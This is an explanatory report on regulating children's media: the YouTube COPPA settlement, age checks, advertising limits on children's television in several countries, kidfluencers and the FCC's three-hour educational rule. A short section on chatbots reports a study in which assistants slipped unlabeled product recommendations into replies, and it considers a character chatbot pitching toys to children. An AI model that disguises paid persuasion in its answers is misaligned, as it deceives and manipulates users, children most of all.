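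Since 2013, the FTC has treated persistent identifiers, such as a cookie number used to recognize a returning device, as personal information. Advertisers need these identifiers to target people by their past behavior. The FTC and New York's attorney general accused YouTube of collecting them on children's channels without parental consent, and in September 2019 YouTube's owner agreed to pay $170 million. YouTube also had to build a system for channel owners to identify child-directed content. Collins notes in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids' Privacy* that some of the settlement's obligations went beyond what COPPA requires.

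The result was the made-for-kids label, which took effect worldwide in January 2020. An uploader can apply it to a whole channel or to single videos. YouTube then turns off personalized advertising, comments, notifications and saving to playlists, and autoplays only other labeled videos next. Software detects videos that uploaders should have labeled but didn't, using signs such as toys, child actors and children's songs. The FTC warned uploaders of penalties of up to $42,530 per video.

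The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, objected that Google had shifted the burden of its own violation onto independent creators. Creators also had a conflict of interest, since they would lose money by applying the label. One creator's advertising prices fell by 73 percent after the change.

The label applies to the video, regardless of who is watching. An adult who plays a labeled nursery rhyme video cannot use comments or playlists with it. A nine-year-old watching an unlabeled video game stream on her father's account sees ads chosen from the account's history.

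### What the settlement did to children's videos

Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *COPPAcalypse?*, measured the consequences for 5,066 of the largest American channels, which released 1.8 million videos between July 2018 and December 2020. They grouped the channels by what each had released before the settlement: 697 had made only children's videos, 597 a mixture and 3,772 none. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they took the change in the children's channels after January 2020 and subtracted the change in the channels that made no children's videos, so that a seasonal dip affecting all channels would cancel out.

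The final version of *COPPAcalypse?*, published in *Management Science*, finds that children's channels released 18 percent fewer videos than they otherwise would have, and that their views fell 20 percent. The channels also put less effort into their videos. The share of original material, as opposed to things like compilations of old songs, fell 9 percent, and the share of videos with captions typed by a person fell 28 percent.

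The working paper reports that 17.5 percent of the children's channels released nothing in 2020, compared with 5.1 percent of the channels that made no children's videos. Mixed channels could switch to other content more easily, and 36 percent of them stopped making children's videos. Educational channels cut their output about as much as the rest, so the losses were not limited to videos that were effectively toy advertisements.

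Small channels declined most. In the quarter of children's channels with the fewest subscribers, uploads fell by 24 percent and views by 36 percent, while views of the largest quarter did not change significantly. Johnson and colleagues think the loss of personalized recommendations explains this, because a system without data about a viewer tends to recommend what is already popular. But YouTube removed personalized advertising and personalized recommendations on the same day, so the study cannot separate their effects. This matters for policy because a government could ban personalized advertising and still allow personalized recommendations.

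The 20 percent fall in views is an average that gives small and large channels equal weight. Because the largest channels kept their viewers, the total time children spent on labeled videos must have fallen by less. Other errors could make the estimate too high or too low. The sample came from a 2021 list of top channels, so it omits channels that had already failed because of the settlement, while some advertising money may have moved to the comparison channels and exaggerated the gap. The pandemic also began ten weeks after the change.

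The study does not settle whether children were better off. They gained some privacy and lost some videos, and nobody knows what they did with the time. Some of the missing videos may still have reached children, because a mixed channel could aim at 13-year-olds instead of 12-year-olds, or stop labeling borderline cases, and keep much of its young audience. Those children would be watching with tracking and comments switched on.

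### Disney's labels

Disney had more than 1,250 YouTube channels and tens of thousands of videos. According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), company policy was to choose one label for each channel and leave it on every video uploaded there. The Pixar Cars channel had the made-for-kids label and the general Pixar channel did not, so very similar clips about talking cars got different labels. Disney also published clips from *Frozen* and *Toy Story* and readings of children's stories as not made for kids. YouTube then collected data from children who watched these videos, showed the children targeted advertising, and could autoplay other videos without the made-for-kids label.

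YouTube's checks caught some of the mislabeled videos. In June 2020 it told Disney that it had relabeled more than 300 of them, but Disney kept its policy of labeling by channel. The government's filing shows that a default can be a weak safeguard, even at a company that has privacy staff and could easily recognize a Mickey Mouse cartoon as child-directed. A label for each channel is easy to administer, but most viewers never see the channel page because they reach a video through search or a recommendation.

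Disney agreed to pay $10 million to settle the allegations, and a federal judge later approved the order, the FTC announced. At the maximum penalty the agency had quoted in 2019, the 300 relabeled videos alone would have cost about $12.8 million. Disney must now run a program to review whether each video needs the label. Disney can stop if YouTube ends the labeling system or adopts technology that determines the age or age range of all its users. In a blog post on the case, the FTC described this clause as an incentive for such technology to spread. The agency was in effect offering to apply the rules according to users' ages instead of videos' content.

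### What the amended COPPA rule changes

In January 2025, the FTC finalized the first major changes to its COPPA rule since 2013. They took effect that June, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of them. To decide whether a service is directed to children, the agency can now consider a company's marketing plans, its statements to other businesses, user reviews and the ages of users on similar services. YouTube's presentation to toy brands is an example of this kind of evidence.

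Companies also need separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to others for purposes such as targeted advertising, and they may not keep the data indefinitely. The definition of personal information now includes biometric identifiers, such as the facial measurements software uses to recognize a person.

The amendments left the cutoff at 13 and kept the actual-knowledge test. In 2023 the FTC proposed to stop companies from using certain data to encourage children to use a service more, but it dropped that restriction from the final rule. COPPA therefore still mainly restricts what data companies may collect from children, and does much less to limit how long companies try to keep them watching.

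### Checking how old a user is

Age assurance covers any method of estimating or verifying a user's age. The weakest method is to ask for a date of birth, which a child can make up. A company can inspect an identity document, often comparing it with a photograph taken on the spot, or rely on a bank, a mobile operator or the parent who set up a child's device to confirm the user's age. Software can also estimate age from a face or infer it from behavior. In August 2025, YouTube began inferring age in the United States to find users under 18. It uses signs such as what users search for, which videos they watch and how long they have had the account. California's law on feeds for minors requires some kind of age check.

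Identity documents are accurate, but few 12-year-olds carry one. Software can estimate anyone's age from a photograph of their face, but much less accurately. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government laboratory, tested six such programs in 2024 and reported an average error of 3.1 years on a large set of photographs, down from 4.3 years in its 2014 test. Errors were generally larger for women and girls. A program with an average error of about three years can usually tell a seven-year-old from a thirty-year-old, but it cannot reliably tell a 12-year-old from a 14-year-old, and COPPA's cutoff of 13 falls between those ages.

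Age checks put everyone's privacy at risk, because a service cannot identify children without also checking adults. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed identity photographs of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age. It is safer to have a separate company check the document, delete it, and send the service only a yes or no, provided the company does delete it. Australia's government-commissioned Age Assurance Technology Trial concluded in 2025 that private and effective checks were possible, but found some providers preparing to keep more personal information than necessary in case regulators later asked for it. A service can also estimate age from behavior without seeing a document, but this depends on the viewing records that children's privacy law is supposed to limit.

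Even a fairly accurate check makes a lot of mistakes on a large service. Take one with 100 million users, 10 million of them under 13, and assume that the check wrongly classifies 5 percent of each group:

| | Classified as under 13 | Classified as 13 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million children under 13 | 9.5 million | 500,000 |
| 90 million older users | 4.5 million | 85.5 million |

Half a million children get the ordinary service, and nearly a third of the 14 million users treated as children are older. The company can adjust the check to miss fewer children, but only by misclassifying more older users. If the check missed 2 percent of the children and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the older users, 200,000 children would get the ordinary service and 10.8 million older users would get the children's version, outnumbering the children using it.

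A single error rate can overstate the harm, because mistakes cluster near the cutoff. The 500,000 would include far more 12-year-olds than six-year-olds, and a 12-year-old is harmed less than a six-year-old by getting the version for 13-year-olds. The rate also hides some harm, because a child who wrongly passes a check may be worse off than one nobody checked. The company now has a reason to treat her as older, so she may get targeted advertising, messages from adult strangers and recommendations that it would have withheld from an account of unknown age.

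An adult wrongly flagged as underage may have to upload an identity document to get his account back, and some adults have none. A 15-year-old mistaken for a younger child could lose access to information about sex or abuse that she has good reason to look up privately. The most dangerous mistake may be placing an adult among children, if the service lets users in the same age group contact each other freely.

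How accurate a check must be therefore depends on what the company does with the result. If the 4.5 million lose only autoplay and personalized advertising, most can put up with it, and those who object can switch autoplay back on without showing identification. But an error rate of 5 percent is far too high if they lose their accounts. A company can avoid the check for features that few adults would miss, such as notifications at two in the morning, by keeping them off unless a user turns them on.

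## Limiting advertising to children

Regulators have tried five ways of limiting advertising on children's television. Some reduce how much advertising children see, and others restrict what companies advertise or how they advertise it.

| Instrument | What it prohibits | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on minutes | Advertising beyond a set number of minutes an hour | Any product and almost any sales technique |
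| Separation | Running from a program into an advertisement without a break | Any amount of clearly separated advertising |
| Host-selling ban | A program's characters or presenter selling things during or next to that program | The same characters selling at other times |
| Product ban | Advertising certain products, such as sugary food, where children are likely to see it | Advertising toys and everything else |
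| Total ban | All advertising aimed at children | Advertising aimed at adults that children also see |

The United States uses the first three. Britain has added a product ban for unhealthy food, and Quebec has prohibited nearly all advertising aimed at children since 1980.

### Twenty years to a cap on minutes

Action for Children's Television (ACT), which four women founded in Massachusetts in 1968, first asked for a total ban. The FCC's *Notice of Inquiry and Notice of Proposed Rule Making* (1971) sets out ACT's petition, which called for no sponsors or commercials in children's programs, no mention of brand names by performers, and at least 14 hours a week of children's programs on every station. More than 2,000 letters and short memoranda supported the petition. About 20 letters opposed it, mostly because the writers thought parents should control what their children watched. Broadcasters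 and advertisers objected that children's programs were too hard to define and that a ban would remove the funding for them.

In 1974 the FCC concluded that children "cannot distinguish conceptually between programming and advertising", but it adopted no binding limits. According to the FCC's *Children's Television Obligations Of Digital Television Broadcasters* (2000), the agency expected stations to stop host-selling, separate programs from commercials and follow the industry's own code, which allowed 9.5 minutes of advertising an hour on weekends and 12 on weekdays. Stations separate programs from commercials with a "bumper" of at least five seconds, such as "and now a word from our sponsor", but a four-year-old who doesn't know what a sponsor is would be unlikely to understand it. Action for Children's Television (ACT) challenged the FCC's refusal to adopt the rules it had proposed, and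 in 1977 a federal appeals court sided with the agency in an opinion by Judge Tamm.

ACT and two other groups had more success at first with the FTC, which in 1978 proposed to ban all television advertising to audiences with a significant share of children too young to understand its purpose. For audiences with many older children, the FTC proposed to ban advertising for the sugary foods worst for teeth and to make companies that advertised other sugary foods pay for nutritional messages.

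Two FTC officials later described what went wrong. Westen (2006), who ran the proceeding, still believed that advertising deceived young children when he wrote *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*. Beales (2004) wrote *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* to argue against a new ban on food advertising while he directed the agency's consumer protection bureau. They agree that the main practical problem was that hardly any programs had an audience made up mostly of children six and under, the group the staff found could not understand or evaluate advertising. The program most popular with these children was *I Love Lucy*. A ban on advertising in programs with at least 30 percent young children in the audience would have covered a single network program, the highly praised *Captain Kangaroo*. A 20 percent threshold would have covered 24 programs, but up to four-fifths of their audiences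 would have been older, and most of them aired on weekend mornings, when young children did only 13 percent of their viewing.

Restricting advertisements for sugary foods was just as difficult. Dried fruit and potato chips stick to the teeth, so a rule based on tooth decay might have banned advertisements for raisins but allowed advertisements for soda.

Congress intervened before the staff had finished. The industries that opposed the plan raised $16 million, a quarter of the FTC's budget. Even cigarette companies joined, according to Westen, because they expected to be next. A *Washington Post* editorial said the plan would turn the agency into "a great national nanny". Pertschuk (1981), the FTC's former chairman, quoted the editorial in *Stoning the National Nanny*. In 1980 Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, which briefly shut the agency down. It also barred the FTC from basing this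 rule, or any substantially similar one, on the argument that advertising to children is unfair. In March 1981 the staff recommended dropping the plan.

Westen thinks the agency should have proposed one remedy at a time, because putting them all in one document united every possible opponent. The 1980 restriction is still law, so to issue a broad rule on advertising to children in feeds, the FTC would probably have to show that the advertising is deceptive. That is easier to show for disguised advertisements than for obvious ones.

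The FCC dropped its own guidelines in 1984, and advertising in children's programs increased. In 1987 an appeals court told it to reconsider because it had ignored ACT's evidence that market forces did not limit this advertising, the Los Angeles Times reported in *FCC Told to Review Rules on Children's TV Shows*. President Reagan vetoed a bill to restore limits in 1988. After twenty years of campaigning by ACT, the Children's Television Act of 1990 set the caps that still apply, 10.5 minutes an hour on weekends and 12 on weekdays. The weekday cap matches the industry's old voluntary code, and the weekend cap is a minute looser.

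### Cartoons about toys

A cap on advertising minutes doesn't help much when the program itself promotes the product. The Christian Science Monitor's *Show-length ads* described mid-1980s cartoons as starring the toys that companies were promoting, with the toy companies closely supervising production. Time estimated that in a single year *He-Man and the Masters of the Universe* helped Mattel sell $175 million worth of toys and *Transformers* helped Hasbro sell $214 million worth.

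Critics called cartoons developed to sell toys "program-length commercials." In 1969, after a rival toy maker complained about ABC's *Hot Wheels*, a cartoon named after Mattel's toy cars, the FCC told stations to count some of the program as advertising time. University of Oregon's *Program-Length Commercials* gives a 1974 definition that covered programs "interwoven with" the sponsor's advertising and essentially auxiliary to it. A cartoon developed to sell a line of toys could arguably have met that definition.

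In 1991, the FCC adopted a much narrower definition. A program associated with a product became a program-length commercial only if a commercial for that product ran during it. Education Week (1991) gave the example of *G.I. Joe*, which could continue as before as long as its broadcasts did not include commercials for G.I. Joe toys. The FCC also counted airtime as commercial matter only if an advertiser had paid for it, directly or indirectly, so the plot of a toy cartoon did not count toward the station's 12 minutes.

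ACT's president, Peggy Charren, told Education Week (1990) that the definition was "outrageous", because stations were already forbidden to run a G.I. Joe commercial during *G.I. Joe*. Two senators who had backed the 1990 law also complained that the definition added nothing to existing policy.

The FCC did have reason to be cautious, because a definition that covered every program with its own merchandise would have covered *Sesame Street*, which has a very successful line of toys. Charren distinguished between licensing characters from an established program and building a program around toys. That makes sense, but to apply the distinction a regulator has to work out why someone made the program. According to *Return to Hot Wheels* (Rostron, 1996), the Children's Television Workshop, which made *Sesame Street*, favored a rule on where commercials could go rather than on the commercial nature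 of programs. Rostron argues that the FCC avoided the problem, and proposes that the agency review how each station handles commercialization when its license comes up for renewal. This would be more flexible than a fixed definition, but it would depend on a renewal process that has rarely put a license at risk.

### Hot Wheels again

In late 2018, stations ran a commercial for a playset, the Hot Wheels Super Ultimate Garage, 11 times during eight half-hour episodes of *Team Hot Wheels*. Sinclair, one of the largest American station owners, broadcast these episodes on 85 of its stations and supplied the program, with the commercials already inserted, to stations owned by others.

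The FCC's *Cunningham Broadcasting Corporation* (2022) applied the 1991 definition. A half-hour program may contain at most six minutes of advertising on a weekday and five and a quarter on a weekend. Because the playset belonged to the same brand as the show, each affected episode counted as 30 minutes of advertising. Most stations therefore had eight violations, one for each episode, even though the commercial ran twice in three of them. In an earlier case, a brief reference to *Yu-Gi-Oh!* trading cards in a commercial during the *Yu-Gi-Oh!* cartoon had been enough to make the episode count as advertising. Some owners pointed out that Sinclair had inserted the commercials, but the FCC held them responsible because a station cannot delegate its legal duties to a supplier. According to Communications Daily's *FCC Settles $2.6 Million Forfeiture Against Sinclair for $500,000* (2025), Sinclair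 attributed the error to a miscommunication.

This resembled host-selling, but the FCC found that the episodes were program-length commercials. It would have been host-selling if a character from *Team Hot Wheels* had appeared in the commercial, whether the commercial advertised a toy garage or an unrelated product such as toothpaste.

Sinclair could legally have shown *Team Hot Wheels* every week and run the playset commercial later the same morning, during an unrelated cartoon. A child who watched both would have received much the same sales message as if the commercial had run during the show. The rule makes her less likely to confuse the program with the commercial, but does very little about a program that makes her want the toy.

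### Quebec's ban and fast food

Quebec's law covers commercial advertising aimed at children under 13, whatever the product. The economists Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis tested its effect on fast food, using surveys of household spending from 1984 to 1992. Their test relied on the ban protecting some children much better than others. French-speaking children in Quebec mostly watched French-language channels based in the province, which had to obey the law. English-speaking children in the province could also watch channels from Ontario and the United States, where the law didn't apply.

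Dhar and Baylis measured the difference in fast-food buying between French-speaking Quebec households with and without children, then compared it with the same difference among English-speaking households and among households in Ontario. The comparison with childless households removes the effect of habits shared by all French speakers in Quebec, such as a taste for home cooking. The other comparisons remove the ordinary effect of having children. The remaining difference was a 13 percent fall in the likelihood of buying fast food in a given week. Families who did buy it spent about as much as they otherwise would have. They estimated that the ban reduced spending on fast food by US$88 million a year.

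The surveys began four years after the ban, so they don't show whether purchases fell when it took effect. Anything else that made French-speaking parents in Quebec buy less fast food, but did not affect their childless neighbors, would look like an effect of the ban. Still, the effect appears in the group whose children the law protected best, which is hard to explain if advertising doesn't matter.

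Baylis told the University of Illinois News Bureau that bans work best in an isolated media market, and that a ban by a single American state would be problematic. She did not know how well a television ban would work once children spent more time online. A regional ban is easier to enforce for ordinary online advertisements than it was for television in the 1980s, because a platform selects each advertisement separately and usually has the viewer's approximate location. But when an Ontario YouTuber promotes a toy inside a video, the promotion reaches children in Quebec, as American commercials once did.

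### Britain's audience test

Between 2007 and 2009, Ofcom phased in a ban on advertising food and drink high in fat, salt or sugar on children's channels, in children's programs and in other programs of particular appeal to under-16s. A program fell into the last group if the share of children in its audience was at least 20 percent higher than their share of the viewing population. If children made up 15 percent of the population, the threshold would be 18 percent. The ban would therefore not have restricted candy commercials during the talent show in the earlier example, because children made up only 10 percent of its viewers.

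Ofcom's final review, in 2010, found that children saw 37 percent less television advertising for food and drink high in fat, salt or sugar in 2009 than in 2005. Children aged 4 to 9 saw 52 percent less, but those aged 10 to 15 saw only 22 percent less. This fits a rule centered on children's programs, since older children watch more programs made for adults.

Adams, Tyrrell and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Restrictions on Television Food Advertising to Children on Exposure to Advertisements for 'Less Healthy' Foods*, reached a less favorable conclusion. They examined every commercial broadcast in one region during a week before the restrictions and a week after them, and matched each one to the number of people watching. Unhealthy food made up about the same share of the advertising that children saw in both weeks. Among viewers of all ages, the odds that a minute of advertising was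 for such food rose by about half. Broadcasters almost always obeyed the restrictions, but food companies had apparently moved commercials to programs that were not covered, and many children watched those too.

Ofcom counted how many of these advertisements children saw, while Adams and colleagues measured their share of all advertising viewed. Ofcom's baseline was also earlier, in 2005, and some companies may have cut back before the other study's first week in October 2006. That study covered only two weeks in one region, which is a weak basis for a national conclusion, so Ofcom's figures are the better guide to how much children saw. But Ofcom's review had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the fall the restrictions caused. The study by Adams and colleagues is better evidence that compliance can be nearly perfect while advertising moves to where the rule does not apply.

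Parliament eventually dropped the audience test. Under the Health and Care Act 2022, television channels may not advertise "less healthy" food and drink between 5:30 a.m. and 9 p.m., even during programs that few children watch, such as an early-evening talent show with a mostly adult audience. Companies may not pay to advertise these products online at any hour. After several delays, the restrictions took legal effect on January 5, 2026, although advertisers had agreed to follow them from October 2025.

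The new rules also have gaps. They exempt companies with fewer than 250 employees, posts on a company's own website and social media accounts, and brand advertising that shows no identifiable unhealthy product. A burger chain can still promote its name at six in the evening. The government expected the restrictions to remove 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets. That is less than two calories a day per British child, a small benefit for a rule that also limits what adults see.

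American courts would probably object to that breadth. Beales describes a 2001 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. The Court accepted that preventing underage smoking was a compelling aim, but found that the state had restricted more advertising to adults than necessary.

### Advertising slots in a feed

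Regulators needed audience tests because everyone watching a television channel saw the same commercial. A platform can show a candy advertisement to a father and not to his daughter, even when they watch the same clip on separate accounts. This largely solves the mixed-audience problem that the FTC's staff could not solve, provided the platform can tell with reasonable accuracy who is watching.

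A platform can also count the advertising that one child sees across every channel she watches, which no television station could do. But an hourly cap would need adjusting for short videos. Suppose a feed shows a 20-second advertisement after every five 20-second videos. A child would see 30 advertisements an hour, totaling 10 minutes, which is within the television cap. Limiting both the number of advertisements and their total minutes would make more sense than limiting minutes alone.

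Caps also do not limit how effective each advertisement is. A company that knows a girl has watched six videos about horses can advertise the toy she is most likely to ask for. The European Union's Digital Services Act therefore prohibits platforms from using profiling to target advertising at users they know with reasonable certainty are minors. A toy company can still advertise next to horse videos, as it could on television. In the United States, COPPA restricts the data used for such targeting only when the child is under 13, but some states go further. Maryland prohibits companies from targeting advertising at people they know, or should know, are under 18.

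### Influencers and family channels

Many of the sales pitches in children's videos appear outside advertising slots. In an unboxing video, a child or adult opens a new toy and plays with it on camera, so a bumper can't separate the pitch from the program. If the toy company paid for the video, it resembles the program-length commercials that ACT complained about. If nobody paid, the effect on a five-year-old viewer may be the same, but a regulator has much less reason to call it advertising.

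Charren's distinction does not fit the American channel Ryan ToysReview. The channel began in 2015 with a small boy playing with other companies' toys, and by 2018 stores were selling toys under his name. His toys came after an established program, as with *Sesame Street*, but the program had been about toys from the start.

ACT's old request that performers not mention brands would fit these videos better than the caps Congress adopted. European Union law comes close by prohibiting product placement in children's programs. The FTC relies mainly on requiring influencers to disclose when a company has paid them. In *Protecting Kids from Stealth Advertising in Digital Media* (2023), its staff advised companies not to blend advertising into children's content at all, because young children may not understand a disclosure, but this advice is not binding. Disclosure may also be too weak a remedy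 for older children, given the evidence that they respond to advertising even when they understand it.

Family channels raise another problem, because the child in the video may be doing commercial work. Wei, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem*, examined which features of videos with children are associated with more views. They sampled 5,051 of 58,965 videos from 79 YouTube channels and based their main analysis on the 4,208 from channels centered on children. The researchers used AI models and keyword rules to check the titles, thumbnails and descriptions for six warning signs, such as scripted performance and exaggerated distress. They then compared videos with and without each sign on the same channel, so that a channel's popularity would not distort the results.

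| Feature | Difference in views within a channel |
|---|---|
| Exaggerated emotion used as bait | +65.6% |
| Scripted or staged performance by the child | +56.0% |
| Exposure of private moments | +40.3% |
| Manufactured conflict | +39.7% |
| Challenges | +20.9% (not statistically significant) |
| Product placement and other commercial content | −3.8% (not statistically significant) |

The study cannot show whether YouTube's recommendations or viewers' tastes produced these differences. The software was also least accurate on commercial content. Human reviewers disagreed with roughly a third of its commercial labels in a small sample, and such errors can hide a real difference. More importantly, views account for only part of a family's earnings. A toy company pays the family directly for a placement, so the video can be profitable without attracting extra viewers.

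Even so, advertising limits would miss a problem that the audit points to. A parent who films a child crying because such videos get more views may not be promoting any product. Since 2024, Illinois has required parents to set aside part of the earnings from videos that feature their children. As Wei and colleagues argue, this compensates the child without reducing the parent's incentive to keep filming.

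### Sales pitches from a chatbot

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in ChatGPT and promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from the chatbot's answers, and not show them to users it believed to be under 18. In effect, OpenAI volunteered to follow television's separation rule and a total ban on advertising to minors. Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalize advertising in many countries since December 2025. A conversation can reveal far more to an advertiser than a viewing history does, since a child may tell a chatbot that she has no friends or hates how she looks.

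An advertisement inside a chatbot's answer would be harder to detect. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues had adults use chatbots that worked product recommendations into their replies. Participants struggled to notice the advertising, and rated replies with unlabeled advertisements more highly. When the researchers told them about the advertisements, they found the practice manipulative. There is little reason to expect children to be better at noticing such advertising.

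A chatbot that plays a cartoon character and recommends that character's toys would clearly be host-selling. The FCC's ban on host-selling covers only television, but the reasons for it are stronger for chatbots. Unlike a television host, a chatbot can answer a particular child's objections and bring up the toy again the next day. A ban on paid recommendations in conversations with children would be simpler than a cap on advertising time, because nobody would have to decide how many minutes of a conversation were advertising.

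### Who pays for the programs

Broadcasters have argued since ACT's first petition that limits on advertising deprive children's programs of funding. During the 1978 proceeding, the networks asked what incentive they would have to make programs for young children if they could not sell advertising in them. Beales adds that a ban based on audience share would penalize the programs most successful at attracting young children.

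There is some evidence that limiting advertising reduces the supply of children's content. Many local stations once had live children's shows whose presenters also pitched the sponsors' products. After the industry's code barred presenters from doing so in the early 1970s, advertisers lost interest, and most of these shows had disappeared by the middle of the decade. On YouTube, children's channels released fewer videos after the 2019 settlement, although they lost personalized recommendations as well as personalized advertising. British commercial broadcasters also cut spending on new children's programs in the years around the food restrictions, but in 2003 Parliament had relaxed their obligation to make such programs.

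The experience of 1984 weakens the industry's argument. The FCC lifted its advertising guidelines that year and decided to rely on market forces for educational programs. Stations could then earn more from each hour of children's television, yet the FCC acknowledges that the amount of educational programming on commercial stations "decreased markedly". Cartoons about toys were more profitable. Advertising does pay for children's programs, but it tends to favor the ones that suit advertisers.

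ACT's original petition had allowed for this by combining the advertising ban with a required 14 hours of children's programs a week. The FTC could not do the same in 1978 because it had no power to tell stations what to broadcast. Westen privately thought the FCC could have required the networks to carry children's programs without advertising as a public service.

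## Requiring content that benefits children

The Children's Television Act of 1990 added a second duty because limiting advertising does not give anyone a reason to make a good program. Before renewing a station's license, the FCC had to consider how far the station had served children's "educational and informational needs", including through programs specifically designed to do so. The Act set no minimum number of hours and did not define what made a program educational.

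The FCC's *Broadcast Services; Children's Television* (1996) explains why commercial stations had a financial incentive to air as little educational children's programming as possible. Advertisers pay for large audiences with money to spend, and children's audiences are small. Educational programs draw even fewer viewers, because a program that suits a four-year-old bores a ten-year-old. A station that airs one gives up the money it could have made from another program, while a competitor that airs none does not. Even an owner who wanted to serve children well would lose money by doing so unless competitors had to do the same.

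### Why the 1990 duty failed

The FCC's first definition of educational programming, adopted in 1991, covered any program that furthered children's "positive development" in any respect, and stations took advantage of it. They listed *The Jetsons*, *Power Rangers* and *Biker Mice from Mars* as educational (Jordan, 2000, *Is the Three-Hour Rule Living Up to Its Potential?*). *Policies and Rules Concerning Children's Television Programming* (FCC, 1995) notes that some also claimed general news programs and game shows.

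There was no reliable count of how much educational television was on the air. The broadcasters' association surveyed stations and reported that the weekly average had risen from about 2 hours in 1990 to 3.6 in 1993. Dale Kunkel, a communication researcher, got 3.4 hours from license applications filed in 1992, but he warned that this figure relied on the stations' own judgment of what was educational. Squire Rushnell, who had run children's television at ABC, counted the educational programming that the three networks supplied. Together they offered 11¼ hours a week in 1980 and 1¾ in 1990, and planned 5¾ for 1994–95. The broadcasters disputed his figures. The FCC decided that none of these studies could settle the question, and that any increase had been modest at best.

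Stations also scheduled educational programs at the times that cost them the least, and a program at dawn counted as much toward their duty as one at 4 p.m. The FCC found that about 20 percent of these programs aired before 7 a.m. On weekdays, 1.3 million American children were watching at 6 a.m. and 5.1 million at 7 a.m.

### How the three-hour rule worked

In August 1996 the FCC voted 4–0 for a minimum of three hours a week, Kidscreen's *FCC agrees to three-hour rule* (1996) reported, after broadcasters, producers and campaigners had worked out the terms at a White House meeting. To count as core programming, a program had to meet these conditions:

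- Educating or informing children aged 16 and under is "a significant purpose" of the program.
- It airs between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m.
- It is at least 30 minutes long and has a regular weekly slot.
- The station identifies it as educational on air and in the information it gives to program guides.
- The station states the educational objective and the target age group in writing.

The phrase "significant purpose" came from Disney. The FCC had first proposed education as the primary purpose, and several companies replied that children would not watch a program unless it was also entertaining. The final definition excluded cartoons with a short lesson added at the beginning or end. It treated lessons about friendship or honesty as equal to lessons in science or reading.

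A station could satisfy the FCC rule without airing three hours a week. One that averaged three hours a week over six months was "deemed to have satisfied" its duty, and FCC staff could approve that part of its license renewal. A station with somewhat less could still get staff approval by showing an equivalent commitment through specials, short segments and public service announcements. Any other station had to make its case to the commissioners, which could delay the renewal.

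The FCC had considered a flat requirement, but Quello (1996), in *Statement by Commissioner James H. Quello*, preferred a "processing guideline" because its flexibility would help avoid charges that the government was dictating programs, which the First Amendment restricts. In practice the guideline worked much like a mandate, because a station could avoid doubt about the license its whole business depends on by setting aside three hours, under 2 percent of its week. The FCC reported in January 2001 that commercial stations were complying (*Staff Reports on Children's Educational Television*).

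The agency could count hours of programming but did not want to judge the educational content. It said it would ordinarily rely on a station's good faith about whether a program had an educational purpose, and would review the claim itself only as a last resort. It expected parents to complain about bad programs.

### What three hours a week contained

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania evaluated the programs each year, using Philadelphia as its main test market. For the 1999–2000 season, Jordan and four colleagues scored three episodes of each of 41 programs. They counted a program once for each station that carried it, which brought the sample to 135 episodes. They asked whether the lesson was clear, whether it ran through the whole program, whether it would involve children of the target age, and whether those children could apply it to their own lives.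 They also judged overall quality.

Seventy-seven percent of the episodes were rated highly or moderately educational and 23 percent minimally educational. The weak programs usually aired once a week and many of the better ones aired daily, so only about 11 percent of the educational programs aired in a typical week were minimally educational. Producers and networks had chosen the episodes for 38 of the 41 programs, which may have raised the ratings.

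| Season | Highly educational | Moderately | Minimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98, Philadelphia | 29% | 46% | 25% |
| 1998–99, Philadelphia | 33% | 46% | 21% |
| 1999–2000, Philadelphia | 20% | 57% | 23% |
| 2007–08, Children Now | 13% | 63% | 23% |

The 1998–99 figures come from Schmitt's *The Three-Hour Rule* (1999), which found similar quality in 91 programs from elsewhere in the country. Jordan and Natarajan's later essay put the highly educational share for 1999 at 49 percent, but the original report does not support that figure. Schmitt also found that the rule had fixed the worst of the scheduling, since many educational programs that had aired before dawn now aired when children were awake.

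Stations still used their remaining freedom to air programs with little educational content and to favor teenagers over younger children. Sports programs aimed at teenagers did especially badly in the 1999–2000 evaluation. *NBA Inside Stuff* and *NFL Under the Helmet* counted as educational, although their lessons seldom went beyond working hard to achieve your dreams. Programs for preschoolers fell from 14 percent of the total in 1998 to 7 percent in 2000, while programs for teenagers rose from 23 to 36 percent. Stations had an incentive to make this shift because teenagers have more money than young children, their programs can attract adults, and the advertising limits do not apply to programs for viewers over 12. The FCC had recognized this incentive in 1995 but declined to require programs for particular ages.

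Sports broadcasts often displaced the programs too. In 26 weeks, Philadelphia's CBS station moved two of its Saturday programs 16 times each, and it rescheduled one of them for 5 a.m. Only 7 percent of the market's educational hours fell on weekday afternoons and none in prime time, when the most children were watching.

For a national evaluation commissioned by the advocacy group Children Now in 2008, researchers examined 120 episodes of 40 programs, including some from PBS, the American public television network. They rated only 13 percent of the commercial programs highly educational, according to the University of Arizona's *New study shows reduction in high quality educational programming for children* (2008). PBS programs averaged 9.1 on a 12-point scale, and commercial programs averaged 7.9. The study also found that 59 percent of stations aired no more than the minimum, and 75 percent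 showed their educational programs only on weekends.

The Children Now team used a different scale from Annenberg's, so part of the fall from 20 percent to 13 percent may reflect the scoring. But the minimally educational share was between 21 and 25 percent in all four evaluations. The rule got stations to air the required hours at the required times of day, which the FCC could check from a schedule. It did much less for quality, which the FCC left to the stations. Staff at some stations told GAO that quality was not a high priority when they chose programs.

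All these researchers evaluated only the programs themselves. A clear lesson is a good sign that a program benefits children, but the evidence for *Sesame Street* is stronger because researchers measured outcomes for children.

### Parents did not know about it

The FCC's plan depended on parents who could recognize educational programs and would complain about bad ones. At first, each network designed its own symbol, such as ABC's light bulb and NBC's bald head with glasses. *TV Guide* printed an educational symbol for several months and then dropped it for lack of space. In a national survey that Jordan cites, 45 percent of parents knew that stations identified educational programs on screen. Among parents whose children regularly watched *Oprah* or *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*, more than half thought those programs were labeled educational.

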